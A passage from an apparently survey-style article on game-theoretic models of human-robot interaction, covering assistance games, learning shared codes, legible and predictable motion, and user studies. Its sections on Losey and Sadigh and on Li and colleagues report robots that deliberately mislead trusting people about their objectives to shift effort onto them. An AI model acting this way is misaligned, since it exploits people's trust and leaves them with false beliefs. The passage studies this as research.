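| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

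The new method scales less well with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes. With three ingredients it took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours. Each robot plan must specify how to continue after every possible human action, so adding ingredients greatly increases the number of plans. For larger games, the researchers put the same step into a tree search that samples possible futures. With six or seven ingredients, it was the only one of the three searches they tested that solved the game within 30,000 samples. These solutions are approximate because the search does not examine every plan.

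### A person who makes mistakes

The same update can handle a Boltzmann-rational person. Instead of the highest value, the algorithm uses the average over her possible actions:

$$\alpha_\sigma(x,\theta) = R(x,\theta) + \gamma \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H)\, Q_H(x,\theta,a_H,\sigma) $$

Here $\pi_H(a_H)$ is the Boltzmann-rational probability that she takes each action, given the values $Q_H$. Other models of human error also work, as long as her choice probabilities depend only on these values. The method still assumes that she can foresee how the robot would respond to each of her actions, which is a demanding assumption for someone who makes mistakes.

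The proof of optimality covers only a perfectly rational person. If she is Boltzmann-rational instead, the robot can lower the expected reward by responding better to a mistake, because this makes her more likely to make it. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and her best action is worth 10. If her only other action is worth 0, she takes it 0.7% of the time, and the average reward is 9.93. If the robot could respond so that the mistake was worth 5, she would make it 7.6% of the time, and the average reward would fall to 9.62. Value iteration normally discards any continuation that is worse from every later state, so it would discard the response that leaves the mistake worth 0, even though a robot that could commit to that response in advance would do better.

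### Signalling by doing nothing

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. To test the effect of this assumption, Malik and colleagues simulated such a person and a robot that plans its best response to her. With three ingredients, the pair failed to make the right meal up to 50% of the time, depending on the number of recipes, whereas they always succeeded with the exact solution.

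In the game with the sandwich and the soup, a person who acts as if she were alone starts with a random ingredient from her meal. She adds bread half the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup, so seeing her add bread raises the robot's probability of a sandwich only from 50% to 60%. In the exact solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. If she were cooking alone, waiting would only slow her down, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich.

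This signal works only if both players use the same code, but the game has more than one optimal code. Suppose the robot instead adds meat and then bread, whatever the person does. She can still complete either meal, by adding tomatoes twice or bread once. Someone used to this robot might start a sandwich by adding bread, but she would fail with the robot in the earlier table because it would respond with tomatoes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave settling on one code to future work.

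### People who do not teach

Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot has the wrong model of the person, on a problem with three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated person either taught, as in the exact solution, or acted as if alone, and she was either rational or Boltzmann-rational. They trained a robot for each of these four kinds of person and tested each robot with all four. The table shows how often each pairing of robot and person made the right meal.

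| Actual person | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects Boltzmann-rational teacher | Robot expects rational non-teacher | Robot expects Boltzmann-rational non-teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Boltzmann-rational teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Rational non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

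Success fell to about 70% when the person did not teach, and to about 40% when she was also not fully rational. The robot's model of her accounted for little of this drop. When she was rational but did not teach, a robot that modeled her correctly did no better than one that assumed she would teach. When she was rational and did teach, a robot that assumed no teaching still succeeded every time. The model made a clear difference when the person neither taught nor chose reliably. In that case, the robot with the correct model succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the one that assumed a rational teacher.

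Most of the exact solution's advantage in this game therefore comes from what the person does. A designer who installs the exact robot policy but can't get people to teach should expect a score well below the perfect one in the first comparison.

Whether people teach a robot without being asked is an open question. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary, in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. One robot used the exact solution, and the other assumed that people act as if alone. The exact robot was marginally more successful overall (p = 0.08) and significantly more successful only on the hardest task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. However, participants had been told which robot expected to be taught, ten had a technical background, and each task lasted only two steps. Many said they had behaved similarly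 with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would quickly rule out the wrong recipes. These reports are only a hint that people may teach by default.

### Learning a code together

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (July 2026) asked in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* whether a person and an assistant who have not agreed on a code can learn one by playing repeatedly. In each round, the person has a preference $\theta$ and takes one action. The assistant sees the action and responds with its own, and both receive the same reward. The preference can change from round to round.

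The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, a rule from preferences to human actions and a rule from human actions to responses. The researchers give efficient algorithms for both players whose total reward is at least

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) \times \text{the benchmark's total reward} \;-\; \text{a shortfall}$$

The factor $1 - 1/e$ is about 63%. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the players need about 16 times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall per round. If they agree beforehand on how a sequence of human actions will encode a new policy for the assistant, the shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

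The algorithms are efficient because extra options have diminishing returns. Once the assistant has fixed its response to each human action, the person picks the action that leads to the best result for her current preference. A new response helps only with preferences that it serves better than the existing responses do, so it adds less when there are already many. This property, called submodularity, allows fast algorithms to get within a known factor of the best choice.

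No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless RP equals NP, and most computer scientists believe these two complexity classes are different. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem. Suppose a person can press one of ten buttons, and a robot can bring one of 40 trays, each of which suits some of her possible tastes. The robot has to assign a tray to each button. The best assignment uses the ten trays that together suit the most tastes, and there are about 848 million ways to choose ten trays. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard, and an algorithm with a better factor for assistance games would provide that guarantee.

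This does not contradict the speed of the modified Bellman update. With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, the number of policy pairs in one round is

$$M_H^{N} \times M_A^{M_H}$$

The modified update removes the first factor, which counts the person's rules. The second factor counts the assistant's possible responses to her actions, and it is ten billion when each of them has ten actions. The hardness result means that no efficient method can search these responses well in every game, even over a single round. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular kitchen or workshop may still be easy.

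The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance, because the researchers prove that no learner can keep up with preferences that adapt to its behaviour. The person must also run a learning algorithm, which is more complicated than the assistant's because it works out a policy for both players. The assistant must observe the reward after every round, so a household robot would need some way to tell how satisfied the person was. Each round also lasts only one step. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with one fixed preference, which describes the cooking game and most robot assistance.

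### Too many goals to list

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a much larger problem by giving up on finding the joint optimum. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. There are over 20,000 possible actions and over $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many houses for a planner to store a separate value for each.

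The researchers fix a model of the person, which turns the game into an ordinary POMDP, and then look for the assistant's best response to that model. The modelled person responds to what the assistant has built but does not adjust her strategy to the assistant's policy, so the two cannot develop a new code like the wait in the cooking game.

The POMDP is still far too large to solve exactly. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict, from the history, which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. To choose an action during training, it uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, estimates how many correct blocks each would lead to, and favours the actions that do best. The network also learns to choose good actions directly, and after training it performed as well without simulating futures. A widely used learning algorithm without separate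 predictions barely helped the person, apparently because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to do almost nothing.

The assistant's performance depended heavily on the human model used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, including one trained to be close to Boltzmann-rational and one trained to do the task as well as possible. Building alone, these two completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. They also predicted people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined search with imitation of real players, using data from 18 building sessions by five people. Solving the game exactly for a rational person would therefore require assuming the kind of human model that produced the worst assistants in this comparison.

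With the combined model the researchers chose, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the simulated person's block placements and removals fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. The researchers did not measure how far their assistant was from the joint optimum, which would be impractical to compute in a game this large.

They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people, each of whom built the same house alone and with three assistants, in varying order, after a practice round. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections: when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others misplaced in the same way.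 Fixing her own house showed the assistant what the person wanted, so she did not have to plan the correction as a lesson.

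## Acting when the person does not know what the robot wants

In an assistance game the person has the private information, but in other encounters the robot does. A driver can't see whether an automated car is in a hurry, and someone moving a table with a robot may not know how much of the work it will do. The person has to infer the robot's objective from its actions, so every action also changes what she believes, and the robot can choose actions that inform or mislead her.

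### Beliefs about beliefs

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person setting a table. The robot could carry two plates but comes back with one. If the person assumes it brought as many as it easily could, she concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches some plates herself. A robot that foresees this has a reason to bring one plate even when two would be easy. If she suspects this, she learns less from seeing one plate, and a robot that expects her suspicion may not try the trick, and this reasoning can continue indefinitely.

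A *Bayesian equilibrium* resolves the regress by requiring the two players' strategies and the person's beliefs to be consistent with one another. Let $b_H$ be her belief about the robot's reward parameters $\theta_R$. The strategies must satisfy

$$\mathbf{u}_R^{B}(\theta_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^{B}(b_H); \theta_R\big)$$

$$\mathbf{u}_H^{B}(b_H) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_H}\big[R_H\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R^{B}(\theta), \mathbf{u}_H; \theta_H\big)\big]$$

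and she updates $b_H$ by Bayes' rule, knowing what each kind of robot would do. The software must therefore work out how the robot would act under every objective it might have had, together with her response to every belief she might form.

Losey and Sadigh compare this exact solution with three simpler models. In all four, the robot knows the person's objective.

- *Common knowledge:* The robot plays a Nash equilibrium as if she already knew its objective.
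- *Optimistic:* The robot assumes that it can make her believe in any objective, and picks the one that suits it best.
- *Trusting:* She learns from the robot's actions, but assumes that the robot is playing the common-knowledge equilibrium and is not trying to influence her.

The trusting person solves

$$\mathbf{u}_H^{\text{trust}}(b_H) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_H}\big[R_H\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R^{N}(\theta), \mathbf{u}_H; \theta_H\big)\big]$$

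where $\mathbf{u}_R^{N}(\theta)$ is the robot's Nash plan for the objective $\theta$. This plan doesn't depend on her belief, so the regress stops. The robot can compute the Nash plans first, then how she would learn from them, and finally its own best plan given how she learns.

The remaining problem is a Markov decision process, a planning problem with one decision-maker and no hidden state. Its state combines the physical state, the person's objective and her belief about what the robot wants. The robot predicts, for each action it considers, what she will do now and what she will believe next. It can do this only if it knows her initial belief and how she updates that belief.

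The model still requires computing a Nash equilibrium for every objective the robot might have, so for larger problems Losey and Sadigh propose a further approximation that assumes the person is both trusting and short-sighted.

### The plate game

Losey and Sadigh work through the table-setting example as a game with two steps. In each step, either the robot or the person, but not both, can bring up to two plates. At the end, each player gets 1 point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. The robot loses $\theta_R u^2$ points for carrying $u$ plates in one step, and the person loses $\theta_H u^2$, with $\theta_R = 0.2$ and $\theta_H = 0.25$.

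A player with weight $\theta$ gains $1 - \theta$ from carrying one plate and $2 - 4\theta$ from carrying two. Two plates are better when $\theta$ is below 1/3, one is better between 1/3 and 1, and none is worth carrying above 1. Both players here would carry two if they had to, but each would prefer the other to do it. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the carrying when both weights are common knowledge and below 1/3. The person takes over at the second step if she concludes from the first that the robot's weight is above 1/3.

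The Bayesian and trusting models are solved with two priors, which are the person's beliefs before the game starts. One prior is uniform over weights between 0 and 1.5, and the other is concentrated on low weights.

| Model | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
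| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting, uniform prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bayesian, low prior | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, low prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

With the uniform prior, the approximation gives the same play as the exact solution, although the person reasons differently. A trusting person thinks that only a robot with a weight between 1/3 and 1 would bring one plate, so she estimates the weight as the average, 2/3. A rational person knows that some robots with lower weights would also bring one plate. Bringing one plate and then letting her bring two is worth $3 - \theta_R$ to the robot, while carrying everything is worth $4 - 8\theta_R$. Bringing one plate is therefore better for the robot when $\theta_R$ is above 1/7, so she concludes that the weight is between 1/7 and 1, with an average of 4/7.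 That is still high enough for her to take over.

With the low prior, the two models differ. A trusting person who sees one plate rules out every weight below 1/3, even if she had thought those weights likely. Her average estimate rises to 0.43, so she carries. A rational person still considers weights between 1/7 and 1/3 possible, and her prior makes them more likely. Losey and Sadigh put her average estimate at 0.22, so she leaves the carrying to the robot. The Bayesian robot anticipates this and brings all four plates, while the robot that assumes trust still brings one and expects 2.8.

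If the person is not fooled and the robot carries two plates at the second step, it gets $3 - 0.2 - 0.8 = 2.0$, less than the 2.4 it would get from the exact solution. It could do even worse because the players choose at the same time. If the robot waits for her at the second step and she doesn't come, the table has one plate and the robot gets 0.8. The trick is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the person is trusting is above 50% when the robot can tell in time that the trick has failed, and above 80% when it can't.

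These results also depend on a convention about who takes over, because the second step has two equilibria, as the crossing game does. Losey and Sadigh assume that both players follow the same convention, but acknowledge that this is not generally true.

### When misleading the person is optimal

The plate-carrying robot's objective covers only plates and effort, but misleading the person is its best plan if she trusts it. With the low prior, the robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2 by this deception, compared with the exact solution. Replacing a rational person with a trusting one saves computation, but here it also changes how the robot treats her.

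Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave a patient with too little exercise. Getting the patient to do more may serve her own goal. In the plate game, the person does more work only because the robot prefers to do less, so the same justification doesn't apply. A designer could ask patients to agree in advance to a robot that sometimes holds back, but a patient who knows this may no longer respond as the trusting model predicts.

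Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Each wanted to get the table close to the goal without pushing hard. The weight on effort in the robot's cost averaged 5, but the person initially guessed that it was between 0.05 and 0.15, about 50 times too low. After each push, she adjusted her guess according to the difference between the robot's force and the force she had expected.

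The robot that assumed trust began by pulling the table away from the goal. This made the person think that the robot cared little about reaching it, so she took over. The robot used more force in total than the common-knowledge and optimistic robots, but had a lower overall cost at every learning rate tested. The person's cost was lower too, perhaps partly because her initial guess was so far off that she had been relying on help the robot was not going to give.

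The advantage could disappear when the simulated person was not trusting. Some of these people never changed their guess, and others expected the robot to keep repeating its latest action. The common-knowledge and optimistic robots sometimes did better with them, because pulling the table back wastes effort if the person learns nothing from it. The robot did better when it assumed that the person learned quickly, since it then pulled less. Losey and Sadigh recommend starting with that assumption when the robot is unsure whether the person trusts it.

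In the user study, ten volunteers used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a cart. One version of the robot always pushed to keep the pole upright. The other unbalanced the pole at the start of the task to get the volunteer to take over. With the second version, volunteers controlled the cart for more of the time (p < 0.001), but the pole stayed upright for less of the time (p < 0.05). The table shows the volunteers' average answers on a 7-point scale.

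| Statement | Always helps | Unbalances the pole first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the robot's objective | 5.45 | 5.05 | 0.38 |
| The robot wanted to keep the pole upright | 5.60 | 3.45 | < 0.001 |
| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 | < 0.01 |

Participants were about as confident that they understood the second robot as the first, but they tended to be wrong about the second robot's goal. This is reasonable evidence that a robot can mislead people through its movements alone. It is weaker evidence for the trusting model, because the researchers wrote both robots' rules by hand instead of computing them from the model. People may also have worked harder simply because the pole was falling.

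### Planning over another player's estimate

Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, developed a faster method based on a similar assumption. One player knows everyone's objective, and the others estimate that player's objective $\theta^*$ as they go. Each learner acts as if everyone, including the informed player, were playing the equilibrium for the learner's current estimate $\hat\theta$. The informed player minimises

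$$\rho_1 \times \text{task cost} \;+\; \rho_2 \sum_j \|\hat\theta_j - \theta^*\|^2$$

where $j$ runs over the learners. The second term penalises false beliefs, and the designer chooses how much it counts.

The algorithm first solves the game as if the objective were common knowledge. When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the feedback policies are linear in both the state and the objective, so the same formula covers every objective. The informed player then solves a single-agent problem over the physical state and the learners' estimates of the objective. For nonlinear games, Li and colleagues use the iterative linear-quadratic method for the first stage and its single-agent version for the second. In an experiment with two robot arms lifting a pot, the algorithm computed each action in less than 0.1 seconds.

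Under certain conditions in the linear-quadratic case, the informed player can provably shrink the learners' errors by at least a constant factor at every step. If that factor were one half, less than 0.1% of the error would remain after ten steps. The proof uses the ordinary equilibrium policy for the true objective, so the informed player does not need to exaggerate its movements to get this guarantee, although exaggeration can make learning faster.

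They also show that when $\rho_2$ is zero and the learners start with the correct estimate, the informed player can, under certain conditions, still get a strictly lower cost than in the game where everyone knows its objective. Its equilibrium policy is already a best response to the learners' policies, so the gain has to come from moving their estimates away from the truth. A positive $\rho_2$ makes this deception less attractive. In the plate game with the low prior, a penalty above 0.4 for misleading the person would make the robot carry all the plates.

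An informed player with $\rho_2 = 0$ may also leave an error uncorrected because correcting it isn't worth the effort. In one simulation, a person and a robot moved a table that started at an angle of about 35 degrees, and only the person knew the desired angle. When the desired angle was 17 degrees, the robot's belief converged more slowly than with a baseline that ignored the robot's learning, but the person's task cost was lower. When it was 63 degrees, the person did correct the robot's belief. In all these tests, the learner was an algorithm, and the informed player knew its starting estimate and update rule. If the learner were a person, a designer would have to guess both.

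### Rewarding clear behaviour directly

A simpler approach is to reward the robot for being easy to understand. Dragan describes a robot that models the person as an observer who infers its objective with the same Boltzmann-rational update that robots use to infer people's. The robot then picks the motion that maximises her belief in its true objective, or adds this belief as a bonus to its usual reward. Researchers call such motion *legible*. For example, a robot arm reaching for the right-hand of two bottles swings further to the right than it needs to, and people identify its goal sooner. The robot doesn't need to compute an equilibrium because the observer only watches. Dragan regards the bonus as a stopgap, since clear behaviour should follow from solving the interaction well.

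In the plate game, a legibility bonus would make the robot more honest. The trusting person expects a robot with a weight of 0.2 to bring two plates, so a robot with that weight brings two if the bonus for showing her its true weight is large enough. The robot then gets 2.4 and she gets 4, whichever prior she has. With the low prior, this matches the exact solution.

Sometimes the person knows the goal but not how the robot will reach it. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan *t-predictable* if she can infer the rest of it from its first $t$ actions. They model her guess with the Boltzmann formula. If $c$ is the cost of the remaining actions, the probability that she guesses them correctly is

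$$P(a_{t+1:T} \mid a_{1:t}) = \frac{\exp\big(-\beta\, c(a_{t+1:T})\big)}{\sum_{\tilde a} \exp\big(-\beta\, c(\tilde a_{t+1:T})\big)}$$

where the sum covers every way of finishing the task. Suppose a robot has to visit several targets, and its most efficient first move leaves two possible routes with lengths of 10 and 10.2. With $\beta = 1$, she guesses the shorter one 55% of the time. If a less efficient first move leaves routes of 11 and 14, she guesses correctly 95% of the time. The second plan is longer but easier to coordinate with.

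The sum can have many terms, so Fisac and colleagues keep only the most efficient ways of finishing. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut produced the same plan as the full calculation 242 times for $t = 1$ and 263 times for $t = 2$. When the plans differed, the shortcut's was on average 99% as predictable as the best one.

Fisac and colleagues tested the model online with 200 people, who watched a robot visit up to two targets and then guessed the order of the rest. The model's predicted success rates correlated with people's actual success rates at 0.87. People guessed best when the number of targets they saw matched the number the robot had planned for. But the robot that planned for two often confused or frustrated them with its first two moves. The formula helps explain this, because the cost of the first $t$ actions cancels out and the robot is not penalised for starting oddly. They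 suggest optimising a weighted combination of predictability at different stages.

In a second study, 14 people steered a toy robot that had to reach certain targets before a larger robot did. They succeeded significantly more often when the larger robot's plan was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the predictable robot. Participants had to anticipate the larger robot to succeed, so this is good evidence that predictability helps when people need to know what a robot will do next.

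### When showing less is better for both

If the robot and the person have the same objective, the robot has no competing interest to serve by misleading her, but informing her can still take too long. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) avoids the regress by assuming that the person responds as well as she can given mistaken ideas about the payoffs. Each time the robot takes an action, there is some probability that she learns that action's true payoffs. In the paper's table-clearing task, the robot deliberately fails early on so that she learns what it can't do.

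Whether the robot should try an action the person does not yet understand depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose an action she already understands yields a reward of 3 per round. Another yields nothing until she understands it and 5 per round afterwards, and each attempt has a 50% chance of teaching her. With ten rounds left, persisting with the new action yields about 40 on average, compared with 30 for the familiar one. With three rounds left, the familiar action yields 9, and trying the new one yields at most 8 on average. Nikolaidis and colleagues show that the best policy is quick to compute if the robot can observe whether she has learned. Otherwise, their method needs $3^m$ states for $m$ robot actions, or 59,049 for ten actions.

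Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, found a similar trade-off in a Bayesian game with a shared reward. The person doesn't know whether the robot is capable or limited. The value of a physical state $s$ and belief $b$ is

$$V(s,b) = r(s) + \max_{a_H,\,a_{R,1},\dots,a_{R,N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} b(\theta_i)\, V(s_i', b_i')$$

where $a_{R,i}$ is the action of a robot of type $i$, and $s_i'$ and $b_i'$ are the state and belief that follow. As in an assistance game, one maximisation finds both players' actions.

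In one example, a person and a robot start 0.6 units from a near block worth 1 and 1.4 units from a far block worth 2. They have five steps, and only a capable robot can move towards the far block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. In the optimal solution, both types of robot head for the near block, so she never finds out which type she has. This depends on her learning slowly. If she could identify the robot's type from a single move, she could start towards the far block and still turn back in time, for an average reward of 1.2 instead of 1. In simulations, hiding the robot's type was optimal more often when interactions were short or the person learned slowly.

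Sagheb and colleagues then compared this robot with one that received a bonus for revealing its type. In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with each robot, and in an in-person study, 13 people built block towers with a robot arm. Both groups earned more with the robot that hid its type, and neither group significantly preferred either robot. In the tower task, participants identified the robot's type 48% of the time when the robot hid it and 75% of the time when the robot revealed it.

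These tasks favoured hiding information, because the researchers chose short interactions in which their solution was to reveal nothing. In the tower task, choosing the same size of block as the robot earned 0.5 and choosing a different one lost 0.5, while each taller block added only 0.1. Compared with a match, a single mismatch therefore lost as much as ten taller blocks gained, so knowing that the robot could lift them was worth little. A fixed bonus for clarity does not change with the value of the information, so a designer who uses one needs to check that people will have a use for the information and time to act on it.

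## Testing the assumed person against real people

A designer can check a model of the person by comparing its predictions with choices people have already made, or by building robots that use rival models and letting people interact with them. Both checks are needed, because a model that predicts people well can still produce a robot they dislike.

### Scoring a model on choices it has not seen

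To test predictions, the designer sets some recorded encounters aside, fits the model to the rest, and then calculates how probable the model makes each choice in the encounters it has not seen. A standard score adds the logarithms of these probabilities over the held-out encounters $i$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \log P\big(u_H^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}, u_R^{(i)}\big)$$

Suppose an automated car pulls in ahead of a driver, who either brakes or keeps her speed. One model gives an 88% chance that she brakes, and another gives 62%. If drivers brake in 14 of 20 held-out encounters, both models predict the right choice 70% of the time, because both rate braking as more likely. But the second model fits better, because it gives the full set of choices more than seven times the probability that the first does. The difference matters if the car would pull in when the chance of braking is 88% but wait when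 it is 62%.

The held-out encounters should come from people who supplied none of the training data, because otherwise a model can score well just by learning individuals' habits. They should also include situations where the models predict different actions. In the two-driver example, if the robot chooses an assertiveness of 2, a person who plays the Nash action and a person who responds to the robot's plan both choose 2, so the robot can't distinguish them. If the robot chooses 3, the first person still chooses 2, but the second drops to 1.5.

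Recordings usually show how people treat each other, and people may treat a robot differently. A robot can also create situations that the recordings don't contain. The second kind of test therefore needs at least two robots that differ only in their model of the person. The Sadigh driving study varied the car's reward instead. The teaching pilot with two cooking robots compared models, but its tasks had only two steps.

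### Walkers who pass each other

In *Understanding Human Avoidance Behavior* (2016), Turnwald, Althoff and colleagues tested whether people who walk past each other behave as if they were at a Nash equilibrium. Eight people, in four pairs, walked between marked positions while a motion-capture system recorded 1,020 trajectories. The paths crossed in ten of the 17 combinations of start and goal positions. Both walkers knew both goals.

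The researchers turned each combination into a game. A player's options were all the paths that the same person had walked between those two points, including paths recorded when the partner was heading somewhere else. In the simplest version, a path's cost was its length, or infinity if the walkers would collide. The researchers compared three models:

- In the *simultaneous* model, both walkers choose at once and reach a Nash equilibrium.
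- In the *sequential* model, one walker chooses first and the other responds. The first to choose is the person who more often entered the recording area first.
- In the *prediction-based* model, each walker assumes that the other will head for her goal at constant velocity, and picks the cheapest path given that forecast.

They then measured how closely each model's solutions resembled the pairs of paths that the two people had walked together. For each combination, they used a statistical test to check whether the solutions were closer to the real pairs than the other possible pairs of paths were. The table shows how many of the 17 tests each model passed with five cost functions from earlier research.

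| What the cost function measures | Simultaneous | Sequential | Prediction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Curvature, weighted by distance from the goal | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Time | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Time, acceleration and facing the goal | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Progress, speed and distance from the other person | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The equilibrium models did at least as well as the prediction-based model with every cost function, and usually much better. This supports the argument that walkers take each other's reactions into account. The evidence that they choose simultaneously is weaker, because the simultaneous and sequential models did not differ significantly in how closely their solutions resembled real walking. Turnwald and colleagues suggest that the sequential model may have passed fewer tests because it had fewer equilibria, which left smaller samples. The prediction-based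 model may have had the same problem, since it produces only one pair of paths for each pair of walkers in each game.

The tests were also easy to pass. Some of the other possible pairs of paths would have led to a collision, so a model could gain an advantage just by ruling those out. When a game had several equilibria, the researchers pooled them, so a pass doesn't show that the model could predict which side the walkers would choose. They did not fit the cost functions to these recordings, which gives some of the protection of held-out data, but they did use the recordings to set the collision distance for each pair.

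### People who meet the planner

Turnwald and Wollherr (2018) turned the simultaneous model into a planner in *Human-Like Motion Planning Based on Game Theoretic Decision Making*. Every tenth of a second, the planner generates a set of possible paths for each walker, finds the equilibria, and follows the one closest to what the walkers have been doing. Its cost function includes only path length and collisions.

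In an online study, 227 people each watched 24 short animations of pedestrians and judged whether the movements came from recordings of people or from software. They judged 71% of the real recordings and 69% of the Nash planner's animations to be human. The figures were 43% for *reciprocal velocity obstacles*, in which all walkers follow the same rule for avoiding each other, and 30% for *social forces*, which treats walkers as particles that repel each other.

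In the second study, 27 people wore a virtual-reality headset and walked across a room while a virtual man called Bill crossed their path. Each participant did this 30 times. Bill copied an experimenter's movements in ten of the walks, followed the Nash planner in another ten, and used reciprocal velocity obstacles in the remaining ten. The two ratings in the table run from 1 (very comfortable or cooperative) to 9 (not at all).

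| Measure | Experimenter | Nash planner | Reciprocal velocity obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be human | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| Comfort rating | 2.70 | 3.84 | 3.17 |
| Cooperation rating | 2.66 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Average closest distance | 1.04 m | 0.84 m | 0.98 m |

Participants did not significantly distinguish the Nash planner from the experimenter, but they found it less comfortable and less cooperative than either alternative. It started avoiding them later and passed closer to them. Adding a cost for closeness could make the robot keep more distance, but in the 2016 comparison the cost function with such a term was the worst at reproducing real walking because it often kept walkers too far apart. A designer may need one cost function to predict what people will do and another to decide how the robot should behave around them.

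People could not tell the planner from a human, which is good evidence for the planner as a whole but not for the equilibrium model alone, because neither study included a robot that used the same paths and costs but only predicted what the person would do. With only 27 people, the second study could also have missed a modest difference, and Turnwald and Wollherr acknowledge that the planner's paths visibly differ from the experimenter's. Bill's human appearance and name may have made people more inclined to judge him human.

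Bansal and colleagues did compare robots that made different assumptions about the person. Six people used a gamepad to steer a simulated arm, which had to pick up an object and place it near a second arm doing the same. Each participant completed six trials with each of three robots:

- The *Defensive* robot prepared for the person to take whichever route to her goal was worst for the robot.
- The *Selfish-Nash* robot followed the equilibrium that was best for itself and expected her to make way.
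- The *Bayes-Nash* robot estimated which equilibrium she had in mind, using a social norm and her movements so far.

The Bayes-Nash robot had caused fewer *safety stops* than the Selfish-Nash robot in the earlier simulations, but with real people it caused the most of the three robots. In a safety stop, the software freezes both arms to prevent a collision. The Defensive robot was slow, as expected, and took 36.2% longer than the Selfish-Nash robot to complete the whole task.

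Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the two robots that had fixed habits. Safety stops became less frequent over the trials with those robots, but with the Bayes-Nash robot they rose at first and then levelled off. The robot arm also moved faster than people could steer theirs, which may have taught them to wait for the selfish robot. The sample was too small for significance tests, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Small samples are common in this field. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on people and machines that adapt to each other, includes studies with two and seven participants.

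Even so, the pilot shows a problem with the simulations, which gave people fixed personalities. The real participants changed their behaviour within six trials, and people may find it harder to adjust to a robot that keeps changing in response to them.

### Reaching an equilibrium by trial and error

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this mutual adjustment in a very simple game. A participant moved a mouse, or a finger on a touchscreen, and saw a bar whose height was her current cost. She was told only to make the bar as small as possible. Its height also depended on a number she never saw, chosen by a machine that had its own cost. Each of the three experiments used a different group of 20 people.

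In the first experiment, the machine continually adjusted its number to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, participants' choices ended near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, they ended near the leader-follower equilibrium with the person as leader, which was better for her.

The two-driver example shows why speed can matter. Suppose the person sees a bar with height $(v-3)^2 + uv$ and adjusts $v$ until the bar stops shrinking. If the robot changes $u$ slowly, she keeps settling on her best response to its current value, and both end up at the Nash plan of 2. If the robot instead responds instantly, $u$ always equals $3 - v/2$, so the height of the bar is

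$$(v-3)^2 + v\big(3 - \tfrac{v}{2}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - 3v + 9$$

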